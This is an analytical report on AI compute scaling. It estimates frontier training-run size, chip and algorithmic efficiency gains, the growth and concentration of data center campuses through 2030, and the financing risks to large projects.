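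Astra gives a rough idea of the recent growth rate. If its 100,000 chips ran for 100 days at 30% utilization, they performed about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. That is 2.6 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier and was then the largest known run. At four- to fivefold growth a year, compute should have increased 5 to 6.5 times in 14 months. Astra would be on trend if the run took seven or eight months, or if OpenAI used many more than 100,000 chips. Google or Anthropic may also have done a larger run without saying so. The comparison is a reason to be cautious about the figure of 5, though it doesn't show that growth has slowed.

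The evidence on chips is better. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the peak speed per watt of the best chips doubles about every two years. In a forecast from the same year, Epoch AI used a lower rate of 28% a year, based on chips used for training since 2010.

Recent sites fit the higher rate. The record computing capacity of a single campus, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), doubles every seven months, and the record IT power doubles every ten months, so capacity per watt rises by about 43% a year. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 400,000 H100e and 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million H100e and 1.9 GW a year later, which raised its capacity per watt by about 34%.

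### Does the power for a frontier run rise or fall?

If utilization and the length of runs stay the same, the power needed for a frontier run would roughly triple every year. The yearly increase is the growth in computation divided by the gain in chip efficiency, which is 4 ÷ 1.4 = 2.9 with fourfold growth and 5 ÷ 1.4 = 3.6 with fivefold growth.

The measured rate is lower, with the power needed to train frontier models doubling every year as of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Longer runs explain part of the difference. If runs get 20% longer each year, the estimated yearly increase in power falls to a factor of between 2.4 and 3.0.

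Developers have also switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic for much of their training, which roughly doubles the speed of the same chips. Spread over six years, that one-time gain equals about 12% a year and lowers the range to 2.1 to 2.7. A doubling falls just below that range, which is close enough given how rough the inputs are.

For power to fall, the computation in frontier runs would have to grow by less than 40% a year, or chips would have to improve several times faster than they ever have. Developers can make other savings, but each has a limit:

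- Four-bit arithmetic could double the speed of the chips again, if models still train well with it.
- Utilization could rise from 30% to 55%, the highest figure that Epoch AI has recorded for a notable model.
- A run could last a full year instead of 100 days.

Together, these would cut the power for a given run by a factor of about 13. Threefold annual growth would cancel that reduction in a little over two years.

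Developers are also unlikely to make runs that long, because a longer run has to start earlier, with worse algorithms. Suppose a developer has a fixed number of chips and a fixed release date, and must choose its algorithms when the run begins. If algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, the value of a run of T years is proportional to T × a^(−T), and the best length is 1 ÷ ln(a) years. That is 11 months if algorithms improve threefold a year, but only 5 months if they improve tenfold. These figures are too low for real developers, who can change some of their methods partway through. Still, fast algorithmic progress favors shorter runs, which need a bigger site to do the same computation.

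Cost is the most likely thing to stop the growth. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs rises about 3.5-fold a year, while each dollar spent on chips buys 49% more performance each year. If a developer kept its hardware budget for a run constant, the run's computation would grow by 49% a year but its power by only about 6%, so the site would almost stop growing but wouldn't shrink.

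Budgets can't grow at the recent pace indefinitely. Yearly spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, but Epoch AI expects that they won't be able to keep increasing their share for more than a few years. After that, fourfold growth would require the world's spending on AI hardware to more than double every year, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI speeds up the economy dramatically. But even if the computation in frontier runs only doubled each year, the power they need would still grow by about 40% a year.

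### How quickly do algorithms improve?

Algorithms affect power through C, the number of operations. Researchers usually measure *algorithmic efficiency* by how much the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls each year. This measure also includes the effect of better training data, which may account for most of the gain.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a given performance falls. Epoch AI found that it halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the yearly reduction was fourfold, and a study of open models by Gundlach and colleagues found it was threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many tests on a single scale, reports somewhat higher but broadly consistent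 figures.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, gives a far higher estimate of about 60-fold a year. It tracks the least computation that any model has needed to reach each level of capability, then combines the trends into a single figure. One version of the calculation relies on subjective weights for the different levels, so the exact figure deserves little trust.

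Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. This guess is higher than most published estimates because it includes the training that comes after pretraining, for which there is little public data. The wide range is justified because few developers publish how much computation they use, and many train their models to do well on the same tests that researchers use to compare them. Across the published estimates for pretraining, the error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

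The most important uncertainty about site size is whether better algorithms help small runs as much as large ones. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, but 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If other improvements behave the same way, developers with large sites gain the most from them, and part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from running bigger models. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, about a billionth of a run like Astra's, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds at the frontier.

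### The site needed to match an existing model

Reaching a fixed level of capability takes less power over time, because chips do more work per joule and the model needs fewer operations. The table starts with a 270 MW site like the one Astra needed and shows how much power another developer would need to match Astra later in a run of the same length. For each year that passes, the power is divided by the rate of algorithmic progress and by 1.4 for better chips.

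| Algorithmic progress per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 96 MW | 34 MW |
| 3-fold | 64 MW | 15 MW |
| 10-fold | 19 MW | 1.4 MW |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a run that needed a large campus in 2026 would fit in an ordinary data center by 2028. The calculation assumes that a developer repeating the run has the newest chips and knows the latest methods, so in practice that developer would usually need more power.

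The hardware gains are easiest to see with GPT-4. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Fairwater Atlanta could already do 23 runs of that size a month in December 2025. In the 90 to 100 days that the original run took, it could do about 70, so one GPT-4-sized run would have needed about a seventieth of the campus, or a few megawatts. Lee expects Fairwater Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

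Lee's figures hold the number of operations constant, so they leave out gains from better algorithms. A comparison by Epoch AI gives an estimate of those gains. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about the same training computation as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. That suggests an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

Better chips and algorithms both help developers with less computing power follow the leaders. The Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training computation. Chinese sites are still far smaller than the largest American ones. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. Horinger's capacity is equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100 chips, while Astra's 100,000 chips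 are equivalent to about 255,000 H100s.

A run that filled Horinger and lasted as long as Astra's would use about two-fifths as much computation. Better algorithms would make up the difference in about 5 months if they improved tenfold a year, or about 10 months if they improved threefold. But the Chinese developer would need to know about those improvements and use Huawei's chips as efficiently as OpenAI uses Nvidia's.

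Followers can also save computation through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT for about 3% of the training computation. But someone must first train the stronger model, so copying a frontier model with little computation isn't evidence that a small site could have produced the original.

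### Why developers still build bigger

When a developer finds a way to train a model with half the computation, it can use half as many chips or train a better model on all of them. Competition pushes developers toward the better model. While algorithms were becoming several times more efficient each year, developers also increased the computation in their largest runs about fivefold a year.

GPT-5 is one clear exception, since OpenAI trained it with less computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that the company concentrated on the later stages of training and used a smaller model. Scaling those stages up to a larger model would have taken more time, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something.

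Earlier GPT models each used about a hundred times more computation than the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, so other developers may also have avoided such large increases.

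The frontier can therefore advance for a while without larger runs, but OpenAI's total computing needs did not fall. Its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so it could use whatever it saved on GPT-5's final run for experiments. Epoch AI predicted at the time that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up the later stages of training, and Astra was the company's largest run ever.

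The larger run produced a model with a narrow lead. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Astra scored 166 in September on Epoch's index of general capabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much computation Fable 5.1 took, so it's unclear from the scores how much of Astra's lead came from the size of its run.

### Does a frontier run need several campuses?

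Each of the five largest campuses could now hold at least three runs of Astra's size, so a developer would not have to split such a run for lack of a big enough site. It might still split one because its chips are scattered or its best campus is busy.

OpenAI could also use much more computation than Astra did without leaving Abilene. Huang wrote that 400,000 more chips were "coming online next". He did not say where, but the complete Abilene campus has about that many in total. A run that used all the campus's chips for the same length of time would use four times as much computation as Astra, which is close to a year's growth at the recent rate.

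After that, the answer depends on whether runs grow faster than campuses. The computing capacity of the largest campus has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. In the summer of 2026, Astra's chips had about 23% of the capacity of Colossus 2, then the largest campus at 1.1 million H100e. If the computation in frontier runs grows fivefold a year and runs don't get longer, that share rises by half each year, and a run outgrows the largest campus after about three and a half years. With fourfold growth, it takes more than seven years.

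Frontier runs could reach that point sooner if they grow unusually fast. Epoch AI projected that the largest run of late 2027 would use 2.5 million H100e, which is about ten times the capacity of Astra's chips and more than any campus has today.

OpenAI does not seem to have wanted all its computing capacity in one place. It had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and Microsoft took over an adjacent 900 MW site. The campus in Shackelford County, 20 km from Abilene, is designed for about 3.6 million H100e, enough for a run 14 times the size of Astra's. A run that used both campuses would count as spanning two under the 10 km rule, but it would avoid most of the difficulties of training across several states, because a signal travels 20 km of fiber in about a tenth of a millisecond.

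## What do construction plans and published forecasts imply for 2028 and 2030?

Campuses will be much bigger by 2028, but the largest will probably still hold only a few percent of the world's AI compute. If Meta's Hyperion opens on schedule in January 2028, it will have about 3.7 million H100e, two and a half times what Colossus 2 has now. That would be roughly 2% to 5% of the world total, compared with 2% to 3% for the largest campus in 2024 and 2025. Plans for 2030 are less certain. The biggest planned campus, in Ohio for OpenAI, would start at 4.25 GW and depends on lenders remaining willing to finance such projects.

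### The record for a single campus

The record computing capacity of a single campus has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated this trend from only ten observations. When it randomly varied the capacities and opening dates within their margins of error 1,000 times, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3- and 5.1-fold a year.

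The table compares some of the record holders with the trend line. The last three rows are projections that Epoch AI made in June 2026.

| Date | Largest campus | Capacity, H100e | Capacity on the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 260,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 480,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 1.4 million |
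| October 2027 | Goodnight, Texas (Google) | 2.0 million | 3.9 million |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 3.5 million | 4.6 million |
| January 2028 | Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 3.7 million | 5.3 million |

Epoch AI expects no campus to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then a return to the trend. Even then, Hyperion would be 30% below the trend line. The increase from Colossus 2's current capacity to Hyperion's in 13 months equals growth of about 2.3-fold a year, or a doubling every ten months. Epoch AI also reviewed the known projects that could set a record and concluded that the record is unlikely to grow faster than the trend through 2028.

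The 10 km rule changes one entry, Abilene. Epoch AI lists Microsoft's site next to Abilene separately and expects it to have 1.5 million H100e in November 2027. Counting it and OpenAI's part as one campus would bring Abilene to about 2.5 million H100e, more than Goodnight but less than Cedar Rapids.

### The largest planned campuses

Ranking the campuses by power gives a different order, partly because some will use more efficient chips. These are the five largest by final size in Epoch AI's November 2026 list, which includes only projects where construction has started.

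| Campus | Main users | Final IT power | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Together they would have 9.1 GW, about twice as much as the five largest campuses today. (The New Mexico campus is Project Jupiter, for which the section on power gave 1.3 GW, so its planned size is uncertain.)

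These plans also fall short of the recent trend in power. If the largest campus's power kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's 1,246 MW, it would reach about 4.3 GW by the second quarter of 2028, almost twice as much as Fairwater Wisconsin. The fastest builders go from empty land to a working data center in under two years, so a developer could start a site now and open part of it by then. But building 4.3 GW in 18 months would far exceed anything they have done.

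The Ohio campus would reach that size later. According to *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike* (Mitchell, 2026), OpenAI will be the tenant and Nvidia is backing part of the lease and power commitments. The first 4.25 GW would come online in stages between 2028 and 2030, and Nvidia may extend the deal to another 3.75 GW. Each generation of hardware could include about 1.5 million Nvidia chips, 15 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra.

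Nvidia expects OpenAI to replace the chips several times over the 20-year term. The campus could therefore gain computing capacity long after construction ends, without more land or power. This is a reason to expect today's large campuses to stay important even if new ones open elsewhere.

Nobody appears to be planning a campus large enough to keep the size record on trend until 2030. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach nearly 40 GW by the end of that year, about five times the full size of the Ohio project. The growth of single campuses will almost certainly slow well before then.

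### The largest campus as a share of world compute

The share is the largest campus's capacity divided by the world total. If the campus record grows 3.3-fold a year and the world total grows g-fold, the share after t years is:

share(t) = share(0) × (3.3 ÷ g)^t

The world total roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, the share would rise by only a tenth each year, for example from 2.0% to 2.2%. Campuses can grow much larger while concentration barely changes, because chip makers are also selling enough hardware to fill many other sites.

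The table uses Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures for 2024 and mid-2025, and its estimate that about 20.2 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. The last column assumes that chips take three months to install, so the chips operating in December are those sold by the end of September.

| Date | Largest campus, H100e | Sold worldwide, H100e | Share of chips sold | Share of operating chips |
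|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 | 5.0 million | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| June 2025 | 300,000 | 12.6 million | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| December 2025 | 470,000 | 20.2 million | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| November 2026 | 1,475,000 | About 48 million | 3.1% | 3.9% |

The largest campus grew almost fivefold between September 2024 and December 2025, but its share of operating chips barely changed. If chips took six months to install instead of three, its share in December 2025 would be 3.7%.

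The rise in 2026 is less certain because the world total in the last row is an extrapolation. It assumes the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported for computing capacity in November. The 2026 figure also comes just after Colossus 2 expanded. No much larger campus is due for almost a year, so the share should fall again, to below 2% by September 2027 if the world total keeps growing at that rate.

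The same calculation for January 2028 starts from 20.2 million H100e and applies two years of growth. Computing capacity doubles each year in the slow case and triples in the fast case, a range that Epoch AI suggested in May 2026 was consistent with the growth in spending.

| World growth per year | Sold by January 2028, H100e | Hyperion's share of chips sold | Hyperion's share of operating chips |
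|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 81 million | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| 2.6-fold | 137 million | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| 3-fold | 182 million | 2.0% | 2.7% |

The middle case is the most likely on current evidence. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of Nvidia chips. By contrast, Broadcom's quarterly shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to about 2 million H100e, more than the entire capacity of Colossus 2.

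AI 2027's older *Compute Forecast* provides a useful check. It assumed that each year chips would become 1.35 times more efficient and production would grow 1.65-fold, for combined growth of about 2.2-fold. It put the world total at 18 million H100e for 2025, slightly below Epoch AI's estimate of sales, and at 100 million for 2027. Hyperion would be 3.7% of the 2027 total.

Hyperion's size is also uncertain. Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates for record holders to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about 80% of the time, though it considers projections less certain than past figures. In the middle case, an error of that size in either direction would put Hyperion's share of chips sold at 2.1% or 3.5%. If Hyperion and Cedar Rapids are both late, the record holder will be either Goodnight or the combined Abilene campus, with 1.5% to 1.8% of chips sold.

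The results are similar for the five largest campuses. At the end of 2025, they had about 8% of all chips sold, and in November 2026 they had about 10%. The five largest in Epoch AI's projections for January 2028 would have about 9% in the middle case.

### What forecasters expect for 2030

Campuses have already outgrown Epoch AI's forecast of single sites of up to about a gigawatt. For clusters of more than 10 GW, Epoch AI expected developers to link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. It said little about clusters between 1 and 10 GW, which include all the largest current projects. The Ohio campus would reach 8 GW at full size, and the developer Crusoe says it designed a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming to grow to 10 GW. If either reaches that size, developers will have stayed with single campuses for longer than Epoch AI expected.

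Other forecasts extend past growth in power:

- Epoch AI found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year, and projected 9 GW for the largest one in 2030. Counting back at the same rate gives 0.56 GW for 2026, less than half of what Colossus 2 has, so campuses are well ahead of this forecast.
- A report by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI expects a leading training run to need more than 4 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems. It also expects the United States to have more than 50 GW of AI capacity, up from about 5 GW when the report came out.

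A 4 GW run would barely fit in the first part of the Ohio campus, and only if OpenAI had finished that part and used it for nothing else. A developer without a site that big would have to make its run smaller or longer, or spread it over several campuses. If the forecast for training runs is right, linked campuses will probably become common at the frontier around 2030, even though a single campus could hold several runs the size of 2026's largest.

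The Ohio campus would still be a small part of the world's compute. The Information cites a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of data center demand in 2030, which is probably only the AI portion, since McKinsey's figure for all data centers is 219 GW. The campus's first 4.25 GW would be 2.7% of the 156 GW, and its full 8 GW would be about 5%.

Analysts also disagree about what to count. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis ranks groups of linked campuses as single AI supercomputers. At the start of 2026, its two largest were Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, and New Carlisle came fourth. None of the Google campuses in those clusters is near the top of Epoch AI's list. As companies connect more of their sites, forecasts based on single campuses will become less useful for estimating how much computing one training run can use.

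### Two developers could take a much larger share

Compute could become far more concentrated in a few companies than on a few campuses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustrative scenario, it supposes that their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Starting from 20%, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

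Epoch AI later estimated that the two companies had 2.9 million H100e, or about 18% of operating chips. Under the same assumptions, their share would rise to about 32% by January 2028. If each year the world total grows only 2.6-fold and the two companies still quadruple theirs, their share would be 42% by then.

Some evidence suggests they can grow that fast for a while. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before, and forecast internally that it would have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW. But Epoch AI expects that within a few years they will no longer be able to grow this fast, and they may also lose share to Google, Meta or the developers of open models.

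OpenAI's computing may not become more concentrated by 2028. At the end of 2025, its largest campus held at most 21% of its computing. If OpenAI has 12 GW by 2028, Fairwater Wisconsin would account for at most 19% of that, and less if Microsoft uses part of the campus.

The Ohio campus could change that. According to Mitchell, OpenAI's existing and planned commitments total about 12 GW of Nvidia hardware through 2030, or 16 GW if the Ohio project expands. Ohio would have 35% of the 12 GW or half of the 16 GW. OpenAI has also announced deals for 6 GW of AMD chips and 10 GW of chips it is designing with Broadcom. If it installs all of those chips elsewhere, Ohio's share of the combined total would be 15% to 25%.

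### How accurate were earlier completion dates?

In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when five campuses would pass 1 GW of total facility power, including cooling. It defines each date as the earliest point at which the site is expected to reach that level. The last column gives estimates of facility power based on later figures for chips and IT power, using Epoch AI's usual overhead factor of 1.2 for the large technology companies and 1.4 for others.

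| Campus | Predicted date for 1 GW | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Passed 1 GW around March |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Passed 1 GW between April and August |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | At about 760 MW in November |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | At about 810 MW in November |
| Abilene | July 2026 | Passed 1 GW around the start of November |

All five projects seem to have been late, though the power estimates are rough enough that Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus could already have passed 1 GW. The three that clearly reached 1 GW were between two and six months late. Those delays are short for projects that cost tens of billions of dollars, and the predicted dates were deliberately optimistic.

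Other predictions from the same month were more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and the site had slightly more by late November. The first part of Fairwater Wisconsin was due in March and was running by mid-April. But its final completion has slipped from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, a delay of at least seven months.

A similar delay at Cedar Rapids and Hyperion would move both into the summer of 2028. Neither had any computing capacity online in spring 2026. A company with a late building can often install its chips at another site or sell them to a buyer with available power. If that happened, delays at the largest campuses would spread compute out, at least for a few months.

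### Could financing stop the largest projects?

At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, Fairwater Wisconsin would cost about $86 billion and the first part of the Ohio campus about $160 billion. Few companies can pay that from their profits. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

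AI developers have even more trouble borrowing. In 2025, OpenAI looked into building its own campuses and found that it would pay much more for loans than an established company, according to *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* (Tom's Hardware). Lenders offered better terms when Oracle signed the lease, so OpenAI rented from Oracle instead. In Milam County, Texas, SoftBank's energy company will build and operate the campus while OpenAI controls the design.

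Anthropic found another way. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces almost $50 billion of debt behind its plans:

1. A separate company borrows $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go toward the debt. If they stop, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers losses on up to $30 billion of it.
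2. Other companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build five data centers, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the chip debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. Part of that gap is because investors in the $4.5 billion would also be repaid last. On a full $38 billion, the difference would be about $1 billion a year, compared with the $10 billion to $12 billion that Thomas estimates a gigawatt earns. A developer could afford the higher rate but would be in much more trouble if lenders refused to lend at all.

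The five data centers are also evidence that financing can spread compute. Each has between 168 and 430 MW, and four developers are leading or sharing in the projects. By using sites that already had power and permits, Anthropic could add capacity at all five in parallel instead of waiting for one company to build a single 1.4 GW campus.

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the main limit on compute in the near term. But The Information, introducing a discussion with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, says capital has become the main limit. These cloud companies have less money and weaker credit than Microsoft or Google, so financing may be the main limit for them but not for the larger companies.

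Epoch AI reached its conclusion before AI shares fell. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending.

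Lower share prices don't directly stop a project that already has its loans. Investors have committed the money for Anthropic's chips and expect to pay out about $24 billion of it by summer 2027, as the hardware arrives. Campuses that open in 2028 or later are more exposed to lower share prices because their owners still have to buy most of the chips.

Guarantees from chip suppliers would also protect lenders least if demand for AI fell sharply, because Broadcom, Google and Nvidia all earn money from the developers whose payments they support. OpenAI or Anthropic might stop paying just as their guarantors' own sales dropped. Nvidia argues that it could pass the Ohio site to another customer, which is plausible if only OpenAI gets into trouble but much less so if the whole industry does.

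A financing squeeze would probably affect the most ambitious campuses most, but they are unlikely to disappear, because developers build them in stages and can stop after any stage. The Ohio campus could end up with one or two gigawatts instead of eight and still be among the world's largest AI campuses. Ownership would probably become more concentrated, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon can keep borrowing on terms that young cloud companies cannot get.
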